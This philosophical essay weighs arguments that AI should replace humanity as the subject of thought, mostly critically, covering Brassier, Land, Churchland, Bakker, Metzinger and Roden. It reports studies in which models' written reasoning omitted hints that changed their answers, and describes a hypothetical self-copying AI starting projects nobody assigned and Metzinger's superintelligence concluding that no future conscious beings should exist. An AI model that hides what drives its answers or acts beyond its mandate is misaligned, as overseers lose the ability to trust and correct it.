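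The end is not quite certain either. In *The End of the Universe*, the mathematical physicist John Baez describes a universe that keeps expanding "if dark energy works as we expect". Brassier himself believes that our best current theories will probably turn out to be wrong, which must include those behind this forecast. This weakens his realism less than it might seem to, because his realism never depended on certainty. If thought merely could end while other things carried on, those things do not depend on thought. The world could therefore be independent of us even if we lived for ever.

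Brassier also thinks that extinction cancels the meanings people find in life. He calls this nihilism and sees it as the consequence of reality's indifference to human values. The universe may well be indifferent, but values can still be real features of human lives. A dinner party can be worthwhile even though everyone goes home afterwards. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly argued in his 1971 essay "The Absurd" that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing in a million years matters now, including the fact that our lives will no longer matter then.

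Brassier wouldn't want this kind of comfort. He thinks that the interests of thought and the interests of life can conflict, and he sides with thought. In an interview with 3:AM, he said that knowing that nothing matters "matters because it makes a difference to thinking". It may well make a difference, but that isn't enough to make it matter, since a headache also makes a difference to thinking. Brassier has to value truth to prefer this difference to a consoling illusion, so he still holds at least one value despite his nihilism. The four-step argument for replacing humanity also depends on valuing truth.

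### Why Brassier turns to science

Brassier sides with thought against life and draws a lesson from extinction, but he doesn't want extinction to come soon, and his argument gives no reason to want it. Learning from extinction requires somebody who can understand it, and the dead can't. According to Lê, Mark Fisher, a member of Land's Warwick circle, contrasted Land, who wants a way to experience the death of thought even though nobody can, with Brassier, who treats it as a "speculative and cognitive challenge".

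Land and Brassier both use Freud's death drive. Land turned it into a tendency of energy to run down, while Brassier starts from Freud's guess that early organisms survived because their outer layer died and became a shield. He suggests that this first death left a trace that living things keep trying to absorb, and that philosophers continue the effort when they come to terms with extinction. This speculation about psychology and biology has little evidence behind it, but the case for a mind-independent world doesn't depend on it.

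Brassier trusts science because scientists keep replacing their own pictures of the world, as when Einstein's theory of relativity showed that Newton's picture was incomplete. According to Lê, Brassier thinks each such change reveals a gap between our concepts and reality that science never closes for good. This gives him what Land lacked, a way for human thinking to correct itself against a world it did not make. Land treated physics as a set of dogmas whose defenders kept declaring it complete, while Brassier cares more about how physicists revise their results.

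### Why Brassier rejects Land's conclusion

Mackay and Brassier's *Editors' Introduction* to *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's writings, praises their "unalloyed brilliance". But in September 2010, shortly before the book came out, Brassier criticised Land at a symposium on accelerationism at Goldsmiths, University of London. He asked how Land could bypass representation, and complained that Land no longer asked whether a thought was true, only whether it intensified the process it belonged to.

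A programme of intensification needs somebody to want it. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021), a set of notes on the talk, quotes Brassier's question, "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" This is less paradoxical than it sounds, since a patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic chooses to be unable to choose. But the patient expects to wake up healthier, whereas no human will be left after the end of humanity to see that Land's plan has worked. Land could say that the machines will be there, but he would then have to explain why their success should count as ours. Xenogothic adds that if capitalism drives us as a driver drives a car, it is unclear what we contribute by calling for more speed.

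Brassier's main objection is that Land makes a human institution, global capitalism, stand for reality itself. In a 2009 interview that Lê quotes, Brassier says that capitalism rests on the "banal personal and psychological traits" of its brokers, managers and shoppers, whom he calls its "indispensable support system". Nothing these people do will change how the sun burns its fuel, so the sun is a much better example of something indifferent to us. Land might say that he is only using the capitalists for ends they do not share. Brassier answers that in practice nobody can separate what Land does from what the capitalists want.

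Even a fully automatic economy without people would be only one of the many things in the universe. Like a glacier, it would be inhuman without being reality as it is in itself.

### The reply that science depends on capital

Lê thinks Brassier gives up on politics too quickly, and bases his reply on Fisher and Reza Negarestani. Negarestani agrees with Brassier that capitalism is a human institution. But science depends on capitalism, which pays for much of it and profits from the results. If Land is wrong to see capitalism as a way out of human self-centredness, Brassier can't leave it in place and expect science to escape. Negarestani accuses him of "utopian trust" in a peaceful coexistence between science and capitalism. Lê concludes that people who want science to go on correcting our self-image should oppose capitalism, though he concedes that Negarestani doesn't specify what this politics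 would look like. Fisher looked to art to change how people experience themselves as well as what they believe.

Brassier had once partly moved towards this view. Lê notes that in a 2004 essay he considered whether the accumulation of capital might be a more basic condition for philosophy than science is. Ten years later he defended what he called Prometheanism, the claim that we have no reason to assume a fixed limit to how far people can transform themselves and their world. Lê thinks even this is more about understanding ourselves than practical politics.

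The reply is strongest on how scientists' questions are chosen. A company is more likely to fund research into a drug it can patent than into one it can't. Money can affect the answers too, as when a company leaves a failed trial unpublished. But a telescope shows the same sun whoever paid for it, and other researchers can expose a hidden trial if they can get the data. An article from Endnotes, a communist journal, asks how critique is possible if capitalist social forms determine the production of knowledge. If they determined all of it, they would determine Negarestani's criticism as well. So the reply gives a good reason to watch who pays for science, but not to distrust all of its findings. The same reply applies equally to machines, since a company that builds an AI also has a say in what the AI works on.

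### From the end of thought to thinking machines

Lyotard's HE concludes that thought should move into machines, but Brassier does not. The death of the sun is not enough to support that conclusion. The conclusion also requires that continuing thought is worth something and that embodied beings can't do it themselves. SHE would add that what the machines do must be worth continuing. Even if all of this is true, it justifies only building machines that are well equipped to continue thought, and people can do that without giving the machines control over humanity.

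The end of the universe makes HE's case harder to defend, because machine thought will also end, only later. If ending makes thought futile, machine thought is futile too, and if it doesn't, human thought can be worthwhile now. A fair reply in HE's defense is that a trillion years of thinking is better than five billion. But this is a reason to want more thinkers or longer-lasting ones, and it doesn't count against including humans or having them in charge.

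People have also drawn the opposite practical lesson from treating a disaster as certain. e-flux's *Nothing but the End to Come* discusses a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders in which Noah acts as though the flood had already happened. A listener is so shaken that he offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false". The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy concludes from this that we should imagine a catastrophe as fated in order to prevent it. The essay calls his advice a dead end, but people who believe that everything is dead already may still respond by protecting what they have.

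The timescale is an even greater problem for anyone who uses the sun's death to argue about the present. Astronomers expect the slowly brightening sun to make the earth too hot for life in roughly a billion years, long before it becomes a red giant. Another century of deciding who should lead inquiry would take up one ten-millionth of that time. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could come much sooner, and might be a good reason to want minds that could survive it. But anyone who argues from such dangers must also count the danger of handing control to a machine that nobody understands.

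## Eliminativism: the argument that humans are wrong about their own minds

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) argued that the kind of scientific revision Brassier admires may one day change how humans understand their own minds. This is eliminativism, the view that everyday mental notions such as belief and self refer to nothing real and that science will drop them. The novelist R. Scott Bakker and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger have reached related conclusions about choice, meaning and the self. If they are right, humans misunderstand the thinking that the four-step argument would hand over to machines. None of the three argues that AI should lead that thinking instead, and reaching that conclusion from their claims takes several further steps.

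### Beliefs and desires as a theory

When a woman runs for a bus, onlookers assume that she wants to get to work and believes the bus is about to leave. Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears "propositional attitudes", because each is an attitude towards something a sentence could state. Churchland argues that such explanations rely on rough laws. For example, anyone who fears something wants it not to happen, and anyone who hopes for something is pleased to discover that it is so. He calls these laws folk psychology and compares them to physics. Physicists assign numbers to objects, such as a mass of two kilograms to a stone, and their laws use the relations between numbers. In folk psychology, we assign sentences to people and use the relations between sentences, such as one implying another. Churchland concludes that folk psychology is a theory and could therefore be false.

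On Churchland's view, introspection does not settle whether beliefs exist, because people who look inward and find beliefs are applying folk psychology to themselves. They may be as mistaken as the ancient stargazers who thought they could plainly see the heavens turning around the earth.

Churchland then judges folk psychology as he would any other theory. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a running fielder catches a ball. It does especially badly with learning. If learning means acquiring and storing beliefs, a baby must be able to handle beliefs before it can learn anything, yet handling beliefs is itself something babies learn. The theory's scope has also shrunk. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but they have had to give up such explanations for everything except humans and the higher animals. Churchland thinks we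 are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly form a single account of what humans are, with no place for beliefs and desires.

Scientists sometimes keep an old notion and explain it, as they did when they found that the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules. At other times they drop the notion, as chemists dropped the spirits that alchemists thought lived in metals. Churchland expects scientists to drop the notion of belief too. But he claims only that folk psychology is "a serious candidate for outright elimination", and says the evidence doesn't yet support a stronger conclusion.

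His complaint about sleep is the weakest. Folk psychology need not explain sleep, just as a bus timetable need not explain how engines work. The complaint about learning is better, because learning is how people come to have beliefs. As for the lack of progress, folk psychology may have stayed the same because it works. If a friend promises on Monday to be under the station clock at noon on Friday, she will probably be there, and we could not have predicted this from a brain scan. Churchland admits that this success is remarkable, but he points out that alchemists could also do a good deal with metals. They owed this to craft knowledge they learned as apprentices, and little of it to their theory. The comparison doesn't quite fit the friend at the station, because we predict where she will be from what she believes about the time and place.

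Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, accept that Churchland's argument is valid but deny that folk psychology is an empirical theory. They also think he relies on an unstated promise about what neuroscience will deliver. Neuroscientists have since learned a great deal about sleep, vision and memory, but psychologists and doctors still ask people what they believe and want, and nobody has a better way to predict what a friend will do on Friday.

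### The alchemist's defence

In 1981 many philosophers were functionalists, who define a belief by what it does. For them, the belief that it is raining is whatever state, combined with a wish to stay dry, makes people reach for umbrellas. Brains, computers or Martians could all have such a state, so functionalists thought no discovery about neurons could show that beliefs don't exist. Churchland replies that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way, by defining "ensouled by mercury" as whatever state makes a substance shine and melt, and claiming that no discovery about atoms could refute this.

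Churchland extended the comparison to AI. Alchemists tried to make gold by reproducing its surface properties, and he suspected that reproducing the surface of intelligent behaviour might be an equally poor way to make a mind. He expected real artificial intelligence eventually, but by his reasoning, a machine that talks fluently about its beliefs shows only that it can use folk psychology, which may be wrong even when people use it.

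He also imagines three futures without folk psychology. In one, neuroscientists describe mental states as shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, and a spoken sentence is only a projection of such a shape into fewer dimensions. In another, people invent a language far more powerful than any natural one. In the third, surgeons link separate brains in the way that about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of one brain. Churchland estimates that these fibres can carry at least 200 million bits per second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. With such links, he suggests, hockey teams, ballet companies and research teams could coordinate as closely as one person's two hemispheres, and libraries would hold recordings of brain activity. In all three futures, humans understand themselves better and still do the thinking.

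### Can anyone believe that there are no beliefs?

Many critics think eliminativism refutes itself. They argue that a sentence means something only if somebody uses it to express a belief, so if Churchland is right that nobody has beliefs, his own thesis is meaningless and cannot be true. Footnotes2Plato's *Unnecessary Mechanism* (2013), a reply to Bakker, opens with a quotation in the same spirit from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who mocks scientists "animated by the purpose of proving that they are purposeless".

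Churchland answers that these critics assume what they need to prove, because the idea that meaning depends on belief is part of folk psychology, the theory in dispute. He borrows a parallel from his wife, the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people commonly believed that a "vital spirit" made living things alive. Someone who denied this might have been told that without a vital spirit he would be dead and unable to argue. That objection fails because he was denying one explanation of life, not that he was alive.

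This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, but the parallel is incomplete. The man who denied vital spirit could point to his breathing and his pulse, which everyone could recognise as signs of life without mentioning spirits. Churchland needs a similar way to say that his thesis is right and his opponents' is wrong without relying on beliefs. The sentences of his future language are not true or false, but have other virtues that he doesn't describe. Its speakers could not say that folk psychology was false, at least in our sense of the word, so Churchland still has to explain what would replace truth. The first people to doubt vital spirit had a similar gap in their argument, since they had no biochemistry, and they turned out to be right.

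### Brassier's use of Churchland

Brassier discusses Churchland at the start of *Nihil Unbound*, and he too thinks the charge of self-refutation fails. He frames the dispute using the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's contrast between two "images" of humanity. The manifest image is the system of concepts we use in everyday life. In his 3:AM interview, Brassier calls this system extremely sophisticated and lists person, belief, desire and intention among its concepts. The scientific image describes humans in terms of particles, cells and brain circuits. Brassier draws a similar lesson from eliminativism and extinction, since eliminativism removes the comforting idea that people at least know what they are.

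But Brassier objects to what Churchland puts in place of folk psychology. In later work, Churchland described knowledge as patterns of activity in networks of neurons, and held that good theories have virtues such as simplicity, coherence and explanatory power. According to *The Virtuous Brain (always working for the benefit of itself?)* (2010), a blog post on *Nihil Unbound*, Brassier is suspicious of these virtues. Folk psychology also exists as patterns of activity in people's brains, so if every working network has the virtues, folk psychology has them too, and Churchland loses his reason for getting rid of it. If only some networks have them, he needs a standard for telling good patterns from bad ones, which a description of neurons does not supply.

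Evolution cannot supply the standard either. Brains evolved because they helped animals survive, and false beliefs can also help animals survive. A rabbit that runs from every rustle in the grass is nearly always wrong that a fox is there, but it lives longer than a calmer rabbit. The same problem arises for a machine trained to succeed at tasks, because a rewarded answer may still be false.

Brassier did not go on to abandon the thinking subject. Bakker (2015), in *Reason, Bondage, Discipline Bakker on Brassier*, calls Brassier's *Nihil Unbound* a watershed but criticises him for trying "to rescue subjectivity" from what neuroscience reveals about the self. Bakker thinks neuroscience will leave no subjectivity to rescue.

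### Bakker's blind brain theory

Bakker is a Canadian fantasy novelist who began a doctorate in philosophy before leaving academia. In *The Last Magic Show*, Bakker (2012) cites an estimate that the human brain performs some 38,000 trillion operations per second. Hardly any of this reaches awareness. Our ancestors needed information about predators, food and one another, but not about neurons. So the brain has almost no information about its own workings, and no information that anything is missing. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but nobody sees a hole there. Bakker thinks we have a similar blind spot for nearly everything the brain does.

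*Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, an interview by Krašovec and Bauer, gives an everyday example. Someone asks a man who plays Samantha in the film *Her*. He knows that he knows but can't remember, so he gives up and goes back to watching a film. Four or five hours later, the name Scarlett Johansson suddenly comes to him. Part of his brain must have kept searching, but he was aware only of the result. If his friends ask how he remembered, he can only tell them that it came to him.

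Bakker thinks every thought arrives like this. Usually it arrives so quickly that we don't notice the gap, so we credit the thought to a self. He thinks choices arrive the same way. If the man now decides to ring the friend who asked, he isn't aware of what caused the decision, so it seems to begin with him. On this account, free will is how a decision seems to a brain that can't detect its causes. Bakker explains meaning similarly. The name seems to refer directly to the actress because the man is unaware of the long chain of films, posters and brain changes that connects the sound to her.

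There is good evidence that people often don't know why they choose things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Of the shoppers, 40 per cent preferred the pair furthest to the right and only 12 per cent the pair furthest to the left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None of them mentioned the position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

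The shoppers did choose a pair, however. They were wrong about the cause of their choice, just as drivers can be wrong about how a car works and still drive it. Bakker could reply that when people speak of a free choice, they mean one with no hidden causes, and that no such choices exist. Some people do mean this, but others mean only that nobody forced them. Bakker's theory threatens the first idea of choice but leaves the second mostly intact. He regards the theory as empirical and expects neuroscience to show whether it is true.

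### Crash space

People can't see into each other's brains, so they have to rely on shortcuts. They take a smile as a sign of goodwill and a shaking voice as a sign of fear. These shortcuts work as long as the sign stays connected to what it indicates. Bakker uses the term "crash space" for situations where a shortcut seems to apply but no longer works.

*Crash Space* (2015), a short story by Bakker in the journal *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, is about people who can adjust their emotions at will. Guilt normally restrains people because they can't switch it off. Somebody who turns it down a little has less guilt to stop them turning it down further. In a short text also titled *Crash Space*, posted online with the story, Bakker (2017) adds that changes to our surroundings break our mental shortcuts in one area at a time, whereas changes to our brains could disrupt all of them at once.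 Bakker suggests that even a popular treatment for erasing painful memories might have disastrous effects that nobody could foresee.

Bakker also thinks knowledge about brains is already breaking one shortcut, because we stop blaming people once we learn that something in the brain caused what they did. For example, some students whom teachers would once have called lazy now get a diagnosis. Bakker expects moral judgement to become impossible as neuroscientists find more causes. But a student with dyslexia was never lazy, so the diagnosis corrected a mistake. People can also keep holding each other responsible for promises and payments even if they think all behaviour has causes.

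The fear is more convincing when applied to AI. Bakker (2026), in *The ‘Sapir Line’ and the Ongoing AI Apocalypse*, writes that any intelligence able to exploit our unconscious social reflexes is "toxic to society, full stop". In another essay, Bakker describes the Cyberball experiment, in which people in a brain scanner play an animated game of catch with what they think are two other people. The other players are really a program, which eventually stops throwing them the ball, and the participants feel hurt. If a simple animation and a small lie can make people feel rejected, a fluent chatbot can presumably do much more. In the interview, Bakker imagines a hundred thousand chatbots for every person and compares them to invasive species in the habitat where human trust evolved.

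A reader of the 2017 text objected that people have always coped with change and would build new tools to support their judgement. Bakker replied that every such aid "will probably just accelerate the collapse". That is too gloomy as a general rule, since written contracts and double-entry bookkeeping have helped strangers trust each other for centuries. But those tools took generations to spread, while chatbots improve within months. Bakker's fear is therefore a reason to keep AI away from the centre of human life rather than to give AI control over it.

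### Metzinger and the wish to exist

Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that selves do not exist. To control the body, the brain builds a model of the whole organism, including its limbs, position and thoughts. We can't recognise this model as a model, so we take what it depicts to be a self. Errors in the model sometimes reveal that it is one. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

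Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a kind superintelligence that fully respects human interests, understands humans better than they understand themselves, and reasons better about ethics. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they can admit, because evolution has built self-deception into them. It also infers that reducing suffering matters most to people, since they find it more urgent than making a contented person happier. Because nobody can suffer from not existing, the superintelligence concludes that it would be best if no future self-conscious beings existed on earth. Humans can't accept this conclusion because of their "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to stay alive.

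Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment, not a proposal. He doesn't estimate how likely it is, and he says the claim about how much creatures suffer "might be false". As he describes them, anti-natalists want people to stop having children but generally don't want anyone killed. He also considers a happier outcome, in which the machine helps humans change their brains so that their lives become worth living.

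Metzinger does not believe in moral facts, so the machine can't discover that existing is objectively bad. It can only make human values consistent. But the wish to go on living is one of those values, and since evolution produced both that wish and the dislike of pain, he needs a reason to call the first a bias while treating the second as a guide. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor makes the related objection that the result depends on what the machine's builders mean by ethics. If the machine infers values from people's choices, it will never find a bias, because whatever people choose will count as what they value. If it is meant to work out what better-informed people would want, the builders must first decide which of a person's conflicting wishes to correct. Gloor still thinks "existence bias" is a useful concept, and that a carefully designed AI could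 help people think about ethics.

The thought experiment is also an odd basis for machine leadership. Metzinger says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to. He has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because conscious machines might suffer in enormous numbers. If his imagined machine is right about conscious life, its reasoning would count against creating conscious machine successors as well as more humans.

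### From human error to AI leadership

Anyone who uses these ideas to support AI leadership has to show that humans' mistakes about their own minds also impair their thinking about other things. Newton didn't know how his brain worked and spent years on alchemy, but he still explained the motion of the planets. These mistakes are more likely to do harm in psychology, ethics and politics, where human minds are part of the subject.

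Humans' mistakes about their own minds would support replacing them only if humans couldn't correct those mistakes. Churchland's argument doesn't fit this condition well, because humans worked it out and he expects human neuroscientists to finish correcting the mistakes. Bakker is less hopeful, but even he relies on human experiments. In his doctoral thesis *Technihil*, which draws on Metzinger and Brassier, Jon Lindblom treats the scientific study of experience as a resource that people can use to remake themselves.

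Eliminativism creates a further problem for the four-step argument. If nobody really judges or chooses anything, humans are not the subject of thought now and AI can't take over that role. A defender of AI leadership must therefore keep some of the notions that eliminativists want to drop, and it is hard to apply those notions to machines while denying them to people.

Finally, the argument requires AI to understand itself better than humans understand themselves. Conscious Entities (2015), a blog on the philosophy of mind, reports Bakker's view that intelligent aliens would be as blind to themselves as we are, because evolution would have given them no more reason to look inward. AI systems did not evolve in this way, but language models learned to describe minds from human writing, which explains people in terms of beliefs, desires and selves.

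### Do AI systems know how they work?

Researchers can test this more directly in machines than in people, because they can record everything that happens inside a model and compare it with the model's own account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one, as children learn at school. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave a standard explanation instead of the real one.

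Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. People who relied on the written reasoning in these cases would usually have missed what decided the answer.

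Other experiments have found some self-knowledge in AI models. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second letter of an answer they would give. They also trained a different model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, to see whether it could predict the first model as well. Meta's Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, usually the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. So Llama apparently had some information about itself that its past behaviour did not reveal. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a longer story.

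Lindsey went further in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to a concept, added it to a model's activity while the model was running, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. A lucky guess is unlikely to explain this, because the concept could have been almost anything. But the model missed most of the concepts, and the test covers only artificially inserted thoughts.

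Developers have released much stronger models since these studies, and newer ones may describe their own workings more accurately. A machine could also gain an advantage that no human has if engineers let it read complete records of its own activity. It could then study itself from outside, as a scientist studies a brain, without having to rely on introspection. But human researchers can read the same records, and in the study of addition, the researchers rather than the model discovered that it had not carried the one.

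## Posthumanism: minds that humans may be unable to understand

Researchers who read records of what happens inside an AI model assume that people can make sense of what they find. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the British philosopher David Roden considers minds for which this assumption might fail. He defends speculative posthumanism, his term for the view that technology could one day give us descendants who are no longer human. He doesn't predict that this will happen or think such beings would necessarily be better than us or understand more. Bostrom defines a posthuman as having at least one greatly enhanced ability, but Roden points out that our descendants might lose some abilities and gain others that we have no words for. One of his examples is the Borg in *Star Trek*, a collective with impressive technology whose members can't think for themselves.

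### Wide humanity and how to leave it

Roden needs to explain what being human is before he can say that something has ceased to be human. Philosophers have often looked for an essence, such as reason, that every human must have. Roden thinks that if there is a human essence, nobody knows what it is, and that biologists don't need essences. On one common account, a species is a population whose members breed with one another and not with outsiders, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger because of the population it comes from.

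Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, similarly treats humanity as one large network, called wide humanity, made up of people and their languages, laws, cities, machines and domestic animals. A thing belongs to wide humanity as long as it relies on the network to keep it working and contributes something in return. Mobile phones, toothbrushes and pet pigs all belong. People depend on the network too. Hardly anyone, for example, could do long division without written numerals and someone to teach the method.

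According to Roden's disconnection thesis, a being is posthuman if it, or a being it descends from, has stopped belonging to wide humanity because of a technical change. Anything the network of wide humanity produces counts as its descendant, including robots, copies of human minds and children with edited genes. Roden compares posthumans to feral animals. He also requires them to be agents that can act for themselves, because otherwise an old phone in a landfill would be posthuman.

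Suppose a chatbot in a company's data centre outperforms every human scientist. It is not posthuman, because people make its chips, repair its cooling system and supply its electricity. Now suppose a mining company sends an AI system to an asteroid with solar panels and a workshop that can make every part the system needs, including new chips. The company goes bankrupt, but the system keeps running, builds copies of itself and starts projects that nobody gave it. This system is posthuman even if it is much less intelligent than the chatbot. Its copies are posthuman too, although they never belonged to wide humanity. Disconnection therefore depends on an AI's independence, not its intelligence, and an AI could disconnect without understanding anything new.

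An AI that lived on stolen electricity and did no work for anyone would be harder to classify. It contributes nothing to wide humanity, so it doesn't belong, but it still depends on the power stations. Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures*, a blog review of the book, questions whether beings that disconnect would be any stranger than those that stay. The asteroid miner could be quite ordinary, while an AI that never left its data centre might think in ways nobody could follow. Roden can accept this, because his thesis leaves open what posthumans would be like.

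### Must every mind resemble ours?

Many philosophers think we already know something about what posthumans would be like. Roden calls this view bounded posthumanism and explains its reasoning in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*. On this view, every agent must meet certain conditions, and any agent that knows it is an agent can work out what those conditions are. Humans know they are agents, so they can work out what any posthuman agent must be like, just as they can know that a triangle on a distant planet would have three sides without going there. Daryl Wennemann, for example, holds that a true agent must be able to justify its actions by reasons it shares with a community. If he is right, posthumans might have strange bodies and habits, but they would be social beings and would probably use language.

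Roden defends unbounded posthumanism, the view that we have no good reason to expect any such resemblance and can only find out by meeting posthumans. He first argues that people don't know their own experience well enough to say what all experience must be like. The German philosopher Edmund Husserl thought we could discover a condition for experiencing any world at all by examining how time seems to flow. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) replies that although time seems to flow continuously, nobody can attend to it closely enough to check. He calls parts of our experience "dark" because having them doesn't help us understand them. This is a good reason to distrust introspection, but we could find conditions on all minds in other ways. For instance, any mind that learns has to keep some trace of its past. Roden could accept such a weak condition, because it leaves room for minds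 very unlike ours.

In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden then describes a mind that would not meet the thicker conditions, a "hyperplastic" agent that can change any part of itself as finely as it likes and still go on acting. If the taste of milk brought back memories it disliked, it could find the right circuits and cut the link, whereas a person might need hours of therapy. Roden adds a premise from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that every mental event is also a physical event but that no strict laws connect the two kinds of description. The agent could then never be sure what it would believe after altering its circuits. People expect to keep a belief until they come across evidence against it, but a hyperplastic agent couldn't, because its next alteration might delete the belief whatever the evidence. Roden concludes that the agent would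 have no use for notions such as belief and desire, and that we couldn't use them to understand it.

The milk example counts against this conclusion. To cut the right link, the agent must know roughly which circuits carry which memories, and then it can also predict roughly what its alterations will do to its beliefs. Davidson ruled out only strict laws, so his argument allows such rough predictions. Roden answers that rough rules would soon fail for an agent that keeps changing its design, but such an agent could change slowly and test each alteration before making the next. Roden also admits that full hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and offers the idea as a warning that our concepts of mind may not apply to minds very different from our own.

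### If nobody can interpret it, does it think?

Davidson's work also provides the main objection to Roden. Davidson asked how someone could come to understand people whose language she didn't know at all. If they make the same sound whenever rain starts, she may guess that it means "it's raining". But her guess depends on assuming that they are mostly right about the weather and mostly say what they believe, an assumption Davidson called the principle of charity. He concluded in his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" that if she can't find any meaning in the sounds even with the help of this principle, she has no evidence that they are a language. By the same reasoning, if we could never interpret a machine as having thoughts, we would have no ground for calling it a thinker, however complicated its activity was.

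In "Thought and Talk", as Roden reports, Davidson went further and argued that only creatures with language have beliefs at all. He reasoned that to believe something is to hold it true, which requires understanding that one could be mistaken, and so requires the concept of belief. He thought creatures could have this concept only if they could interpret one another's speech. He gave the example of a dog that knows its master is home. If the master is also the president of a bank, Davidson thought, we have no real idea how to decide whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home. But this shows only that we can't state the dog's belief precisely. The simplest explanation for why the dog is waiting at the door is still that it thinks somebody is coming in.

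The argument about interpretation is harder to answer, and Roden begins by asking who the interpreter is. It can't just be anyone alive at the time, because nobody in 1700 could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, but the scribes had certainly been thinking. Davidson's defenders therefore have to say that a thinker is something an ideal interpreter could understand. If this interpreter is a human who knows all the facts, they are assuming that humans set the limit on what counts as a thinker. If it could be any mind, posthumans might qualify as thinkers by interpreting one another. Roden concludes that "in principle interpretability is ill defined" until somebody explains what an interpreter is.

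Roden doesn't think the American philosopher Robert Brandom has explained this either. Brandom traces meaning to social practices in which people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. One of his simplest cases is a ticket-taker who opens a door for people with tickets. Roden, following the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, objects that this behaviour fits many rules. The ticket-taker might be admitting anyone with a ticket, admitting only ticket-holders born within five miles, or admitting people by mistake. Somebody has to interpret the behaviour to say which rule it follows, so Brandom's account presupposes the ability it was meant to explain.

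Roden also proposes a way to recognise agents without interpreting them. In *Posthuman Life*, he defines an agent as any system that maintains itself, to a greater or lesser degree, by making use of its surroundings. The asteroid miner would clearly qualify, but so do bacteria, which few people would call thinkers. So we could use this definition to recognise a posthuman agent, but not to tell whether it thinks.

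Roden's question about the interpreter shows that a machine might think even if no human could ever interpret it, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular machine of this kind does think. Anyone who wants AI to take over as the subject of thought needs such a reason. Land's claim that what lies beyond the singularity is inconceivable has the same weakness.

But interpretation may be unlikely to fail completely. We might understand an AI's request for more electricity even if we couldn't follow its proofs. Roden himself wrote in the earlier essay that we have no grounds for thinking posthumans would be impossible to understand in principle. He suggested that go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways might translate for the rest of us.

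### Judging minds that do not exist yet

If posthumans might be very unlike us, people can't tell in advance whether creating them would be good. Roden thinks it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility, since our own technology might produce them, but that we can't evaluate it either. He argues that nobody can work out what a disconnection would be like from the conditions before it. For example, nineteenth-century logicians such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege laid the foundations for programming languages, but no forecaster of their time could have predicted how computers would change the world.

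Roden concludes that people can judge posthumans only once some exist. He argues that because people have an interest in judging them, they also have "an interest in making or becoming posthumans", at least where doing so would make posthumans easier to understand.

Roden accepts that some disconnections could be disastrous for humans, and that nobody could prove beforehand that one would be safe. But he argues against forbidding every technology with uncertain long-term effects, because that rule would forbid almost everything, including giving up a technology, which has uncertain effects too. He thinks a more reasonable rule would require some evidence of harm before banning a technology, but that this evidence will appear only when the technology is nearly ready. Kasper Raus, reviewing *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says we might not even realise we are making such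 a transition until after we have made it.

This reasoning doesn't justify building posthumans. Doctors have an interest in knowing how a new virus would spread through a city, but that doesn't justify releasing it. A judgement made after a disconnection would also come too late, because posthumans can by definition manage without us, and we might have no way to stop them. If the evidence of danger appears when the technology is nearly ready, people can develop it to that point, look at the evidence and stop. Roden shows only that they may have to go some way towards creating posthumans to learn what the risks are.

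Ignorance about posthumans doesn't justify a permanent ban on creating them, since they might live extremely good lives. Roden says we can't assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans. But the case for replacing humanity with AI requires that world to be better, which we can't assume either. Raus adds that posthumans could be agents without being moral agents, in which case morality as we know it might end. We know fairly well what we would lose if humanity disappeared and almost nothing about what would replace it, which is a good reason to wait.

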